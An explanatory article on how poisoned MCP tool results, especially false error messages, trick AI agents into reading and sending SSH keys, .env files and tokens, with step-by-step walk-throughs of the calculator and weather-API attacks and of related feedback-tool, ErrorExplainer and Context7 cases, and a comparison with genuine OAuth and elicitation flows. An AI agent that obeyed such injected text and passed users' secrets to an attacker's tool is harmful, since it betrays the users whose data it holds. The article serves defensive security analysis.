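# Poisoned tool results and false error messages that make AI agents disclose secrets

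## Tool calls, tool results and what the model reads

An AI agent is a language model that carries out a task by calling tools in a loop and reading what they return. A tool is an ordinary program that does something like look up the weather, open a file, query a database or send an email. The model only produces text, so it relies on tools for any current information and for every action outside the conversation. An attacker who controls what a tool returns can insert a false error, which reports a failure that did not occur and presents a harmful step as the fix, such as supplying a password or the contents of a private file. The agent may then fetch the secret and send it.

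The attack runs on the same machinery as any other tool call, so the machinery comes first.

### Hosts and servers

Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, introduced in November 2024. *Poison everywhere* (Kosman, 2025), a post for the security company CyberArk, lists the steps developers handled by hand before MCP: put the tool's description into the prompt, search the model's output for a call, run the function, and send the answer back as new input. MCP turned this into a standard exchange between programs, so a developer can plug in tools that somebody else wrote.

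The host is the application that runs the model, connects it to servers and decides which calls go through. The code editor Visual Studio Code and Anthropic's Claude Desktop can both act as hosts. A server is the program that offers tools, runs them and returns results. Some servers run on the user's own machine, such as one that gives access to local files. Others run elsewhere, and a company may operate one for thousands of customers. Inside the host, a small component called a client handles the connection to each server, but the difference between client and host doesn't matter for the attack. The server often passes on a reply from an upstream service, such as a weather API.

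The Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026), part of the specification of 28 July 2026, assigns most of the security work to the host. The host manages permissions and consent, and controls what passes between servers. A server should receive only the context it needs, and should not be able to read the whole conversation or see into other servers.

### One call from start to finish

The Model Context Protocol's *Tools*, another part of the specification, uses a weather tool as its example. With the surrounding steps filled in, a call to it goes like this:

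1. The host asks the server which tools it has. The server replies with a tool definition for each: a name (`get_weather`), a description (one line about getting current weather for a location) and a parameter schema, which is a formal list of the inputs. Here the schema requires one input, a city name or zip code.
2. The host combines the definitions from all its servers into a single registry and gives them to the model. They reach the model as text. According to Anthropic's *Define tools*, the company's API builds a special system prompt, the standing instructions that come before a conversation, out of the definitions.
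3. The user asks about the weather in New York. The model writes a call, which consists of the tool's name and the argument "New York".
4. The host picks up the call, works out which server owns the tool and sends the request there. It may ask the user to confirm first.
5. The server runs its code and returns a tool result, in this case a few lines of text giving 72°F and partly cloudy skies.
6. The host adds the result to the conversation and runs the model again. The model either answers the user or writes another call, and the cycle repeats.

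The model runs nothing itself. Anthropic's *How tool use works* states that Claude never receives a tool's code, only its schema and whatever the tool returns. So when a tool reports a failure, the model cannot inspect the tool to check whether anything failed. It can only judge the message against the rest of the conversation.

Each new request to the model repeats the earlier messages and adds the model's reply and the latest results, so text that arrived in the second round is usually still there in the tenth.

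The server receives little beyond the arguments of the calls that the host sends to it, and the full history stays with the host. This protects against a server that tries to snoop directly, but it does not help much if the model puts something private into an argument, because the model reads results from every connected server and can write calls to any of them. Ordinary tools depend on the model copying data from results into arguments. In one of the specification's examples, a shopping tool returns an identifier for a new basket, and the model copies it into its next call to add an item. The protocol treats the identifier as a plain string, and the model can copy a private key, which is also a plain string, in the same way.

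### Definitions come before the call, results after it

The model reads a tool definition before it calls any tool. The host receives the definition when it requests the list of tools, and a person or a scanner can read it at that point. Servers may change their list later, and those that support change notices should tell the host when they do, but at any given moment the definitions are a fixed text that can be inspected.

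A server creates a tool result only when it runs the tool. Two calls with identical arguments can produce different results, and part of the content may come from an upstream service that the server's developer does not control. A result can hold text, images, audio, links to files or entire embedded documents. A server may declare an output schema, which might specify that a temperature must be a number, and the host should then check structured results against it. But the schema is optional, and many tools just return text.

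A poisoned result is a tool result that an attacker has written to make the agent do something its user did not ask for. A false error is a poisoned result that imitates the format MCP uses to report genuine failures.

### Two kinds of error

MCP messages use JSON-RPC, a common format in which one program asks another to run something and gets an answer back. That format allows two ways to report that a tool call went wrong.

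A protocol error means that the request was invalid or that the server failed to process it. For example, the host may have requested a tool that does not exist or sent a malformed message. The reply contains an error code and a short message instead of a result, and the application handles the error.

A tool execution error means that the request reached the tool but the tool could not complete it, for example because an upstream service was down or a date was in the wrong format. The error comes back as a normal tool result, with explanatory text and the `isError` flag set to true. In the specification's example, the text includes today's date and the rule that a departure date must be in the future, which is enough for the model to choose a valid one.

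Tool execution errors and protocol errors differ mainly in whether the model sees them. Under the specification, hosts should pass tool execution errors to the model so that it can correct itself, and they may pass on protocol errors, though this is less likely to help. The Model Context Protocol's *Errors*, a page of documentation for the official TypeScript toolkit, states that the model never sees a protocol error. One example on the page is a tool that fetches notes by their identifier. When the model requests a note that doesn't exist, the error text lists the notes that do, and the model tries again with one of those. The page advises developers to put the recovery hint in the error text, because the model has nothing else to work with.

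If a tool's code crashes unexpectedly with an exception, the toolkit catches it and passes the exception's message to the model as text. With that toolkit, almost any failure inside a tool therefore produces text that the model reads. A Model Context Protocol proposal has since clearly put faulty inputs in the same category.

This helps an attacker because the server both sets the error flag and writes the text, and nothing in the protocol verifies that a failure occurred. An output schema doesn't prevent this, since the TypeScript toolkit skips the schema check on any result with the error flag. The specification requires servers to sanitise their outputs, but a malicious server will ignore that. It only recommends that clients validate results before passing them to the model, and checking a message's format doesn't establish whether it is true.

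### Why a model may follow text in a result

Tool definitions, the user's request and tool results all end up in one context, the text that the model reads before it produces its next word. Model developers label the parts. Under OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's public description of how its models should behave, every message has a role, and a tool's response arrives as a new message with the tool role. These messages have "No Authority", so the model should treat any instructions in them as information unless someone with authority, such as the user, has delegated some of it. Anthropic's *Handle tool calls* describes a different format, in which the application returns the result inside a message with the role "user", in a block that identifies it as a tool result.

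These labels do not enforce a separation between instructions and data the way a database can. When a developer uses parameterised queries, the database engine receives the command separately from the data a visitor typed, and it never executes that data, whatever it contains. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection* (December 2025), by David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, argues that language models have no equivalent. A model only predicts the next token (a word or a piece of one) from all the text so far. Labels and training add a distinction between instructions and data that the technology does not have built in, and David C thinks it very possible that nobody will ever fully fix this weakness.

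Attacks that use this gap are called indirect prompt injection. The attacker places instructions in material that a model reads while working, rather than in the user's request. *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023) introduced the concept and showed that text on a web page could steer Microsoft's Bing Chat even when a person looking at the page could not see it. David C gives the example of a job applicant who hides a line in a CV telling the recruiter's AI system to approve the CV. A poisoned tool result is an indirect prompt injection that arrives through a tool.

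In *Can LLMs Separate Instructions From Data?*, Zverev, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2024) proposed a formal measure of this separation, and none of the models they tested scored high. Those models are now old. More recently, in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) wrapped each of a set of ordinary web passages in the labels for five different roles, and trained a simple classifier to tell from a model's internal activity which label was present. Since the passages were the same under every label, the classifier could only learn the effect of the label. They then put messages from real users under the tool label. If labels governed how a model represents text, the classifier should have reported "tool". Instead, in four open models, it gave the text an average probability of 76–88% of being the user's, and never more than 20% of being a tool's.

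Even so, agents do not obey every command they find in a tool result. In a separate test, Ye and colleagues gave agents access to a command line and a local file of secrets, then asked them to summarise a web page containing a fake user command to upload the file. Most of the models uploaded it in 0–2% of attempts, though one small model did so in 26%. The researchers say the models resist because they saw many such attacks in training and recognise them, but that they do not reliably register where text came from. As evidence, they varied the framing around a fixed command over 1,000 attempts. The attack succeeded 2% of the time when the classifier rated the command least user-like and 70% of the time when it rated the command most user-like.

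I would not apply these figures to the largest commercial models, because the classifier work covers only models with 20 to 120 billion parameters.

A false error also differs from the attacks in the study because it can look exactly like tool output and doesn't have to read like a message from the user.

Developers train models to resist malicious instructions in tool results. OpenAI trains its models to give system messages the highest priority, followed by developers, users and tools. Its *Improving instruction hierarchy in frontier LLMs* (2026) reports that extra training on conflicts between these levels made a version of GPT-5 Mini more resistant to such instructions on two benchmarks, with a substantial gain on the company's own fixed set of attacks. A fixed set doesn't measure resistance to an attacker who keeps adjusting the wording.

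### Secrets within an agent's reach

An agent can leak only what it can access, but on a developer's machine that often includes many secrets. An SSH private key, which lets its holder log in to remote computers, normally sits in a standard folder under a standard name, so an attacker does not need to search for it. The code editor Cursor keeps its MCP settings in a file that typically includes the credentials for the user's other servers, so leaking that one file can give an attacker access to several accounts. Many software projects also have a `.env` file with passwords and API keys for the services they use.

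Programs often receive the same secrets through environment variables, which are settings that the operating system passes to a program when it starts. An agent that can run shell commands can usually print the variables its shell has inherited. A tool whose output requests a secret does not need direct access to it, because the agent can fetch it with another tool. If the user has connected a weather server and a file server, the agent can read a file through the file server and send its contents to the weather server.

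Secrets in earlier tool results are easier to overlook. Suppose an agent debugging a website opens a settings file, and the result includes a database password. The password is now in the conversation, so the model can include it in a later tool call without opening the file again.

### The better-known attack, through definitions

The first widely discussed attack on MCP tools put its instructions in the tool's definition. Invariant Labs' *MCP Security Notification* (1 April 2025) called it a tool poisoning attack and demonstrated it on Cursor with a tool that adds two numbers. The tool had an extra text parameter, and its description told the model to fill that parameter with the user's MCP configuration file and SSH private key, and to distract the user with an explanation of the mathematics. The agent read both files and sent them. Cursor asked the user to confirm the call, but its dialog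 did not show the full input, so the user could not see the key. The notification gives no success rate. Invariant Labs recommended showing users the complete descriptions and pinning each tool to a fixed version, so that a server could not change the description after approval. Both measures rely on the malicious text being in the definition, where someone can find it before the tool runs. Two months later Kosman described a variant, the Advanced Tool Poisoning Attack (ATPA), which leaves the definition clean and puts the request in the tool's result.

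## How a false error obtains a secret, step by step

Kosman demonstrates the ATPA first with a calculator and then with a weather tool. He prints the code for both, so a reader can follow the attack line by line and check the code against his description.

### The calculator

The calculator is the adding tool from Invariant Labs' earlier demonstration, including its extra text parameter, `sidenote`. Kosman cut the tool's description to a line about adding two numbers and moved the request for the user's SSH private key into the code that produces the result.

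In his walk-through, the model calls the calculator tool to add 2 and 3. The tool returns a false message that the sum requires the contents of the key file. The model reads the file through a different MCP server and calls the calculator again with the key in `sidenote`. This time the tool returns 5, the correct sum, so nothing in the answer hints to the user that the tool has received the key.

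The printed code doesn't quite match this account. It returns the false error only if `sidenote` contains the word "addition", but in the walk-through the model supplies two numbers and no note. The schema requires a note, so that call would be invalid. If the model wrote a note like "simple addition", it would get the false error, but any note without the word "addition" would get 5. The exchange ends when the model sends a note containing only a key, because that note doesn't include the word and the tool does the sum.

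The demonstration code also does nothing with the key after the server receives it. An attacker would have to add a line that stores the key or sends it somewhere, which is easy.

### The weather tool

Kosman's second demonstration splits the work between two programs. The MCP server consists of a few lines that take a date, request the weather for it from an external API and return whatever text comes back. These lines contain nothing malicious. The false error comes from the API, which somebody else may run. With an invented key, the attack goes as follows:

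1. The user, who has connected a weather server and a file server, asks for the weather on 14 March. The model writes a call to `check_weather` with the argument `03/14`.
2. The weather server inserts the date into a web address and sends the request to the API.
3. The API's code checks whether the value is a date and nothing more. It is, so the API replies with status 400, the web's standard code for a bad request, and an error text. The text presents the contents of the user's private key file as a missing part of the date field, and mentions a function for reading files.
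4. The weather server returns this text to the host as the tool's result, and the host adds it to the conversation.
5. The model assumes that its first call was wrong. It writes a call to the file server, which returns `EXAMPLE-KEY-4F9C`.
6. The model calls `check_weather` again, this time with `03/14 EXAMPLE-KEY-4F9C`.
7. The weather server inserts the longer string into the web address, just as it did with the date. The operator of the API now has the key. The value is no longer only a date, so the API replies with 75°F.
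8. The model tells the user that it will be 75°F.

Neither demonstration sets MCP's error flag. The calculator returns its message as an ordinary string, and the weather server passes on the text of the API's reply but drops the status code. Both calls therefore appear successful to the host. Only the wording of the results signals an error to the model, so a host that looked for flagged errors would miss both attacks.

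### What the printed code leaves open

The tool's description specifies a call that contains only a date, and the API returns the false error to every such call. A developer who tried the tool once would therefore see the request for a private key. Kosman writes that an attacker can make the error appear only under certain traffic or input conditions, and his caption describes the API as harmless until particular triggers occur in production. The code contains no such trigger. An attacker could certainly add one, because the operator of an API can vary its replies at will, but Kosman doesn't demonstrate this part of the attack.

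He also gives no success rates. For each tool, he shows a screenshot of an agent putting the file's contents into the second call, but he doesn't give the model's name or the number of attempts. The screenshots are evidence that the attack could work on some model in the spring of 2025, but they don't show how often it worked or whether it works on current models.

Kosman (2025) went further in the abstract for a conference talk, *Your MCP Server Executes Commands*, describing the attack as "completely evading static analysis". That is fair for the weather server, whose code is clean, but too strong for the calculator, whose source code contains the request for the key in plain English. Kosman's own post recommends scanning source code for this kind of text.

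Errico, Ngiam and Sojan (2025) built a similar attack, described in *Securing the Model Context Protocol (MCP)*. It uses a remote server with one tool that returns software documentation and another that accepts feedback. When an agent submits feedback, the server returns a normal-looking receipt with a reference number and a timestamp, followed by a notice that the company's IT department needs more information before it can process the submission, including the full contents of any `.env` file. The agent is supposed to collect this with its other tools and submit it through the feedback tool. The server reports an incomplete submission instead of a failed one, but the remedy has the same structure as in Kosman's examples. Errico and colleagues add that the server can repeat the exchange to obtain a little more information each time.

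### What must hold at each step

The attack is a chain, and it fails if any one of these conditions does not hold:

1. The agent calls the tool. A false error can't reach the model until the model has picked the tool that returns it. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A2M*, treat this as a separate problem for the attacker. Their method first adjusts a tool's name and description until agents choose it over its competitors, and only then works on the text that it returns. An attacker can skip the first stage if the user has connected only one weather tool and asks about the weather.

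2. The model accepts the remedy. It has to take the message as information about how the tool works. A weather service has no use for an SSH key, and a model that considers this may refuse or ask the user.

3. Another tool can read the secret. In June 2025 a commenter in the Hacker News discussion of Kosman's post observed that all of his scenarios seem to depend on a tool for reading the local disk, and advised against installing one outside a sandbox. That is hard advice to follow with a coding agent, which needs to read files to do its job. The condition also falls away if an earlier tool result has already brought the secret into the conversation.

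4. A parameter can carry free text. Both `sidenote` and the date field in the weather tool are plain strings. The weather tool's description gives the format as month and day, but neither the schema nor the code enforces it, so a date followed by a key counts as valid input. If the tool took the month and day as two whole numbers and checked their range, the key would not fit. Many tools can't be this strict. A search tool has to accept any query, and a feedback tool has to accept any text.

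5. Nothing stops the retry. After the false error the model must make two more calls, one to read the file and one to send its contents, and the host may ask the user to approve either of them.

The protection from the approval step depends on the host and on the user's habits. Huang, Huang and Milani Fard (2026) compared seven MCP clients in *Are AI-assisted Development Tools Immune to Prompt Injection?* They found that Claude Desktop requires explicit confirmation for most dangerous steps, while Cline and Continue, two coding assistants, let users configure automatic approval. Cursor displays commands before it runs them, but the researchers warn that tired users approve them in batches.

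In *Beyond the Protocol*, Song, Shen and colleagues (2025) interviewed 20 people, most of whom had some familiarity with MCP. Nine said they stopped reading warnings and permission requests closely after the first few uses, and five habitually switched on automatic approval. The researchers recruited this small sample through universities, research institutes and personal recommendations, but the behaviour is what one would expect when an agent makes dozens of calls within minutes.

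For some attacks that use a file or shell tool, *Is your AI safe?*, a second CyberArk post (Ashkenazi, 2025), lists as a precondition that the user has already set the tool to "Always allow". With that setting, the host reads the key file without asking for approval. The retry may then be the only call the user can stop, and it goes to a tool that the user approved moments earlier for the same task. Even a careful user may not see the key if the approval dialog cuts off long inputs, as Cursor's did in the Invariant Labs demonstration.

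### Why the retry is the route out

To steal data through an agent, an attacker has to get the agent to read the data and then get the data out. The second step often requires a tool that can send data. Errico and colleagues give the example of a customer support ticket that tells the agent to collect logs from the company's data warehouses and upload them to the attacker's website. The ticket is the attacker's only connection to the agent, so the attack works only if the agent can upload files.

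A false error removes this requirement because the tool that returns the error also receives the next call. When the model repeats the call with the secret added to the arguments, the host sends the secret to that tool. Li and colleagues include this in their definition of information exfiltration, in which the agent retrieves sensitive data from its memory or the local files and sends it as arguments to the attacker's tool.

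Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI security, uses the term "lethal trifecta" for an agent that combines access to private data, exposure to malicious instructions and a way to send data where an attacker can see it. In Kosman's example, two ordinary tools are enough to create this combination. The file server supplies the private data, and the weather tool supplies both the malicious instructions and the way to send the data to the attacker. A user who checks for the combination will probably think of email and web uploads as ways to send data, but not of a weather lookup.

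The retry is also hard to distinguish from legitimate traffic. It uses the same tool and address as the previous call, so a firewall that allows only approved destinations would let it through.

If the server runs on the user's own machine, the retry delivers the secret only to that program, which needs a network connection to pass it on. One participant in the Hacker News discussion described running each server in a sandbox with no network access unless the user grants it. A malicious calculator in this sandbox could receive the key but not send it anywhere. The sandbox would not stop the weather tool from leaking the key, because that tool needs network access to work and sends the key in a permitted request.

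A false error can also lead an agent to write private data to a file. *MCP Security Bench (MSB)* (2025) gives an example in which a tool that looks up medical articles returns a false error, and the agent reads the user's personal information and writes a phone number to a file path that the attacker specified. The attacker still needs a way to read that file.

### Three positions for the attacker

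In the simplest case, the attacker writes and publishes a malicious server. According to Errico and colleagues, the official MCP registry asks publishers only for proof that they own a GitHub repository or a domain, and nobody has to review the code. They add that a server installed on the user's machine runs with all of the user's permissions by default. A malicious calculator server that runs locally can therefore usually open the SSH key file itself, so the attacker has little reason to involve the model. The false error is more useful when the server runs elsewhere, because the server cannot read the user's disk but the user's agent can.

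An attacker can also take over an honest server, or build trust with a harmless version and change it later, which security researchers call a rug pull. Errico and colleagues cite an unofficial server, downloaded 1,500 times a week, for the email service Postmark. In September 2025 a new version began sending a blind copy of every email to an attacker. Many users always ran the newest version, so they received the change without noticing. The Postmark server stole the emails through its own code, without a false error, but anyone who can change a server's code can also change what its tools return. If the server runs remotely, the attacker can do this without the user downloading an update.

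The weather tool shows a third position, in which a harmless server relays malicious text from an upstream service. Song and colleagues define this attack as one in which the server's description and code are harmless, but the tool has to consult a third-party resource that contains malicious instructions. In their own weather example, however, the attacker also publishes the harmless-looking server to lead agents to the poisoned resource. The upstream company may itself be innocent. *MCP-38* (2026), a catalogue of threats to MCP systems, includes API responses that an attacker intercepts or modifies.

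Ashkenazi describes an arrangement that looks the same to the host, but the attacker runs every server in it. The user installs a server that seems trustworthy, and this server forwards each request to a second, hidden server. The hidden server's reply contains both a valid answer and malicious instructions. The host sees only the installed server and does not check where that server's data came from.

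The US National Vulnerability Database's *CVE-2026-75130 Detail* describes a real flaw of this kind in Context7, a popular MCP server that supplies coding assistants with up-to-date software documentation. The server passed instructions from the platform's custom AI instructions feature to agents without sanitising them. An attacker could use the feature to plant text that would make an agent send credentials from environment files to an outside service and delete files on the user's machine. A routine request for documentation was enough to trigger the attack.

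Infosecurity Magazine's *ContextCrush Flaw Exposes AI Development Tools to Attacks* credits the discovery to researchers at Noma Labs and reports that the server has been downloaded more than 8 million times. The NVD entry describes a possible attack, not a known theft, and the planted text would have been instructions, not a false error. Still, the flaw shows that a legitimate, widely used server can deliver an attacker's text to the model.

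### Whether this adds to "be careful what you install"

When Kosman's post reached Hacker News, Willison called it an extension of earlier reports about malicious MCP tools. He didn't think it added much to what was already known, that any tool a user installs "could do terrible things", especially in combination with a tool that reads files. His advice was "Be careful what you install!" He had written some of those reports himself. Two months before, Willison (2025) had discussed rug pulls and tool shadowing, in which a malicious server overrides or intercepts calls to a trusted one.

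Willison is right about the calculator. The user has installed an attacker's program, so it makes little difference whether the attack is in the program's description, results or code.

Another commenter replied that the weather example goes further, because there the installed tool is legitimate and the malicious message comes from the service it contacts, so even a simple request to a trusted website could expose the agent to attack. A third participant said that users can in principle audit a program on their own machine line by line and decide when to update it, but can do neither with a remote program, whose output goes straight to the model.

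One response to this was that web browsers have the same problem and that people have developed many tools to handle it. That experience applies only partly to language models because, as David C argued, they have no equivalent of the fixed rules that limit what a page's code may do in a browser, whatever the page contains.

The reply to Willison succeeds, but the weather tool, though not malicious, lacks checks. It accepts any string as a date and returns any text as a forecast. A stricter version that checked the date and passed on only a temperature would have blocked the attack at two steps. Reviewing a tool before installation could therefore still help, if the reviewer looks for missing checks as well as malicious code.

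The underlying weakness, indirect prompt injection, was not new either. Kosman's narrower contribution was to show that injected text can be disguised as an error from the call the model is trying to complete, and that the corrected call can leak the secret. Willison's lethal trifecta, which he raised in the same discussion, fits the weather example better than his advice about installation does, because it applies to combinations of tools that may each be harmless alone.

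## Forms of poisoned result and how genuine credential requests differ

Kosman disguised his request for a private key as a failed call. The same request could also arrive in a result that reports success, or in one that is written as if it came from the user. *MCP Security Bench (MSB)*, a set of tests for agents that use MCP tools, treats most of these results as a cover story joined to a malicious instruction. In its examples, three of the four cover stories introduce the same instruction, to terminate a particular process on the user's computer. An attacker could replace that instruction with a request for a secret and keep the cover story.

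### What each form claims

A false error claims that the call failed and that the agent must do something before it can have the result. The attacker can choose the reason for the failure:

- **Missing credential:** the message claims that a session has expired or that the request lacked an API key. The agent looks for a suitable key in settings files, environment variables or earlier results, and repeats the call with the key in it.
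- **Missing file contents:** the message presents a file as an input that the tool needs, as in both of Kosman's demonstrations. The agent reads the file and copies its text into an argument.
- **Failed verification:** the message claims that the tool could not confirm who the user is or whether the request is safe. The agent collects personal or system details and sends them as proof.

Verification can also serve as a pretext in a tool's definition. Li, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *Les Dissonances*, studied malicious tools that attach themselves to other tools' work. One of their tools offers to check a location before a travel search and asks for the user's current physical address, ostensibly to warn of a mismatch. The tool received the address whenever the agent had it in context.

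In all three versions of the false error, the harmful step looks like part of the user's task, and the user can still get the right answer.

Some poisoned results imitate a message from the user, saying that the earlier task is finished and something more urgent has come up. The agent then switches to the attacker's task. MSB introduced this form on the reasoning that models follow users' instructions closely, but an attacker can rarely alter what the user typed. Its weakness is that the user could notice if the original question goes unanswered.

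A poisoned result can also redirect the agent to another tool. It contains a false message that the first tool is no longer available, along with the name of a replacement. The agent then calls the replacement, which carries out the attack. To steal a credential, the replacement could have a required parameter for an access token, which the agent would try to fill. Somebody who read only the first tool's result would find no request for a secret.

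*MCPXKIT* (Guo, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a toolkit of 31 attacks on MCP systems, gives an example of the same claim in a tool definition. The description of a malicious tool called `email_sender_v2` states that the old `email_sender` is unavailable.

The last form is an instruction inside an apparently successful result. In MSB's example, a search for a museum's opening hours returns text with an added notice that the agent must follow an instruction so that the user can get the hours and have a smooth visit. Because no error is reported, the attacker has to give another reason for the extra step. MSB assumes that the tool is legitimate and the attacker has poisoned the data it retrieves. An attack through the Context7 flaw would have worked this way, with instructions arriving alongside ordinary documentation. A malicious server can also return such a result. The feedback tool that Errico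 and colleagues built falls between two forms, because it returns a normal receipt followed by a false notice that the submission is incomplete.

### A tool that explains other tools' errors

An attacker can also exploit a genuine error. Li and colleagues built a tool called ErrorExplainer for LangChain, a popular framework for building agents. According to its description, the tool uses a more knowledgeable model to explain error messages. It takes the error text, the agent's system prompt and the user's prompt as inputs.

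When another tool fails, the agent calls ErrorExplainer and fills in the error text and both prompts. The code sends only the error text to GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, and returns the explanation. It asks for the prompts only to collect them. The demonstration just prints them, but a real attacker would send them elsewhere. The researchers found that models often called such a helper instead of dealing with the error directly, even when the message was straightforward.

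An attacker's tool can also collect secrets when the error is real. A legitimate tool reports a failure, and the agent shows the error to the attacker's tool, which can return a useful explanation while collecting everything the agent shares. If the agent includes its system prompt, it may reveal a company's internal instructions. The error text may also contain a secret, such as a database address with the password in it.

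ErrorExplainer's request for data is in its definition, so it isn't a poisoned result in the strict sense. A careful reviewer could ask why a tool needs the system prompt to explain an error. But *Les Dissonances* also shows that a tool can load its description from a remote server when it starts, so the published code may contain only a harmless description.

The paper's overall figures come from automated tests alongside 66 real tools from LangChain and a similar framework, LlamaIndex. The researchers generated malicious companion tools for each real tool, and these collected data from 48 of the 66 at least once in five attempts. That count combines every kind of companion tool, so it is not a success rate for ErrorExplainer.

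### Asking the model or getting the model to ask the user

In the attacks so far, the text contains a request for the secret, which the agent has to find. The attack therefore works only if the secret is in a file, a setting or the conversation.

A poisoned result can instead get the model to ask the user for a secret. Suppose a calendar tool returns a message that the session has expired and that the user should paste a password into the chat. The model relays the request in its own words, the user types the password, and the model includes it in the next tool call. This attack works even if the agent has no tool for reading files, and the attacker can ask for secrets that the user has only memorized or has only on their phone, such as a one-time login code.

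When the agent asks the user for a secret, the user may notice something odd, which they can't do when the agent reads a key file unprompted. But the question appears in the chat as the assistant's own, and nothing shows that it came from a server. The tool result might also contain a link to a fake login page, which sends the secret straight from the user's browser to the attacker, so it never enters the conversation.

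*When MCP Servers Attack* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) includes deceiving the human user among a malicious server's goals. It lists phishing as one of five kinds of attack through a tool's output, separate from hijacking the agent's sequence of steps. It classifies attacks by what they achieve, while MSB classifies them by how the text is disguised, so one poisoned result can fit a category in both.

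### How the host obtains authorisation through OAuth

Honest servers do need credentials, and MCP has proper ways for them to get these. For a remote server that restricts access, the main one is OAuth, a widely used standard that lets a program act for a user without learning the user's password. The program receives an access token instead, a string that gives it limited access. The Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026), part of the July specification, sets out the procedure:

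1. The client inside the host sends a request without a token. The server replies with HTTP status 401, the web's code for missing or invalid authorisation, and tells the client where to find the details.
2. The client uses these to find the authorisation server, which issues tokens for this MCP server, and opens its page in the user's browser.
3. The user approves access there, logging in if necessary. The browser passes a code back to the client.
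4. The client exchanges the code for an access token and attaches the token to the header of every later request.

The browser, the client and the two servers do all of this without the model. If the token later expires, the MCP server must reply with status 401 again, and the client can get a new one. If the token is valid but doesn't cover an operation, the MCP server should reply with status 403 and list the permissions the operation needs. The client then asks the authorisation server for a token with those permissions.

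The specification also limits where tokens can go. A client requesting a token must name the MCP server the token is for. It must not send that server any token except those from the server's own authorisation server, and the server must reject tokens that were not issued for it. A client can easily apply its part of this rule to the header, which it fills in itself. The rule is harder to apply when the model has copied a token into a tool's argument, because the client receives only a string.

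Authorisation is optional in MCP, and servers that run on the user's own machine and exchange messages directly with the host should not use it. They should take their credentials from the environment, so the user normally sets an API key when configuring the server. If the key is missing, the fix is to change the configuration, so the agent does not need to send the key as an argument.

OAuth doesn't make a malicious server safe. Zhao and colleagues point out that a server specifies which authorisation server the client should use, so an attacker can name their own, and a host that doesn't check the address may send the user there. The specification requires the client to record the authorisation server's identity and compare it with any identity given in the reply, but warns that this gives no protection if the recorded identity came from an unvalidated source.

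If the identities don't match in this check, the client must not act on the error text in the reply, or even display it. Hosts have no such rule for the error text in tool results.

### How a server can put a request to the user

The OAuth procedure gives the client access to an MCP server, but it does not give that server access to the user's accounts on other services, such as a code-hosting site. To request that access, or information that only the user can provide, the server can use an MCP feature called elicitation, in which it sends a request that the host presents to the user. The Model Context Protocol's *Elicitation* (2026) defines two modes.

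In form mode, the host shows a form and returns the user's answers to the server. Servers must not use it to request secrets that grant access or authorise transactions, such as passwords, API keys, access tokens or payment credentials, but they may ask for a name or an email address. The host must make clear which server is asking, let the user review and change the answers before sending them, and offer clear ways to decline or cancel.

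Servers must use URL mode for secrets. The server supplies a web address, the host asks the user for consent to open it, and the user enters the secret on the page. The host must show the full address before opening the page and must not fetch the page in advance. It must also open the page in a way that keeps the client and the model from seeing what the user types.

If the user needs to authorise access to a third party, the page can start a second OAuth flow, in which the MCP server receives the token. The server stores the token and must not send it to the client. The secret therefore never enters the conversation, where a later poisoned result could get the model to repeat it.

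A host may support only form mode, and a server must not send it a request in a mode it doesn't support. The Agent Client Protocol, a separate standard for connecting coding agents to editors, similarly bans secrets in forms. If URL mode is unavailable, the protocol requires the agent to use another safe procedure or let the operation fail, rather than fall back on a form.

A malicious server can ignore these rules and put a password field in a form or send the user to a fake login page. Even then, the user would see the server's name on the request or have an address to examine, whereas a question that the model repeats in the chat comes with no name or address to check.

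An honest server can still be used for phishing if it doesn't check who completes the procedure. In the specification's example, Alice starts a request on her own account and tricks Bob, another user of the same server, into opening her link. Bob logs in, believing he is connecting his own account, and the server attaches his third-party token to Alice's session. To prevent this, the server must verify that the person who opens the link is the one who started the request.

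### How a tool result can now ask for more input

Before the specification of 28 July 2026, a server that needed something from the user sent its own request to the client during the call. The Model Context Protocol's *Multi Round-Trip Requests* (2026) replaces this with a new kind of result. Every result now has a type, which is `complete` for ordinary results and `input_required` when the server needs more input.

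Such a result can contain requests for elicitation, for text from the host's model, or for the list of folders that the server should work in. It may also include a string that records the server's progress. The client gathers the answers and repeats the original call with the answers and the unchanged string attached. The server may request more input after each attempt until it has what it needs.

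The genuine procedure now follows much the same sequence as a false error. In both, a call returns unfinished with a request for more information, which the server receives when the call is repeated. In the genuine case, however, the host handles the request and puts the answers in a separate field, so the model doesn't write them into the tool's arguments. According to *Multi-Round-Trip Results*, a page for the Model Context Protocol's Ruby toolkit, once a developer has registered code to handle such requests, the client answers them and repeats the call automatically.

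A host can easily distinguish an `input_required` result from an ordinary one by checking its type. Detecting a request in the text of an ordinary result is harder, and Kosman's false errors would still be ordinary results under the new rules.

Some `input_required` results request text from the host's model, so they go to that model instead of the user. Zhao and colleagues list abuse of this feature as a separate kind of attack. The new `input_required` type therefore shows that a request came through the official channel, but not that the request is safe.

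### A genuine expired token and a false one

Suppose a user has connected an MCP server for a project tracker and asks for a list of open tasks. The call fails with an expired-token error. The expired token could be the one that gives the client access to the MCP server or the one that gives the MCP server access to the tracker. A malicious server could also fake the error.

| | Client's token for the MCP server has expired | MCP server's token for the tracker has expired | False error |
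|---|---|---|---|
| Who is asked | The client, and the user if a new login is needed | The user | The model, which may ask the user |
| Through which channel | HTTP status 401, then a page in the browser if needed | An elicitation request in URL mode, then a page in the browser | The text of an ordinary tool result |
| For which secret | A new token for this MCP server | A login or API key for the tracker | Whatever the attacker names |
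| Who receives it | The authorisation server receives any login, and the MCP server receives only its own token | The tracker's login service or the MCP server, through the web page | Whoever controls the tool or the service behind it, through the repeated call |

The two genuine columns describe servers that follow the specification. Some legitimate servers don't follow it, which makes false errors harder for a model to recognise.

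The model can tell from a message's text who is being asked for a credential. If the message asks the model to supply one, for example by finding a new token and sending it, something is wrong, because the specification does not allow third-party credentials to pass through the client at all. A report of an expired token does not by itself show that the result is poisoned, because an honest server may also tell the model that the tracker rejected its token.

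Even a tool's request for a secret as an argument does not prove an attack. The Model Context Protocol warns developers against copying passwords, API keys and tokens from a tool's parameters into HTTP headers, where other systems on the network could see them. This warning implies that some tools do take secrets as arguments. Such a request is bad practice, but it may come from a careless developer rather than an attacker.

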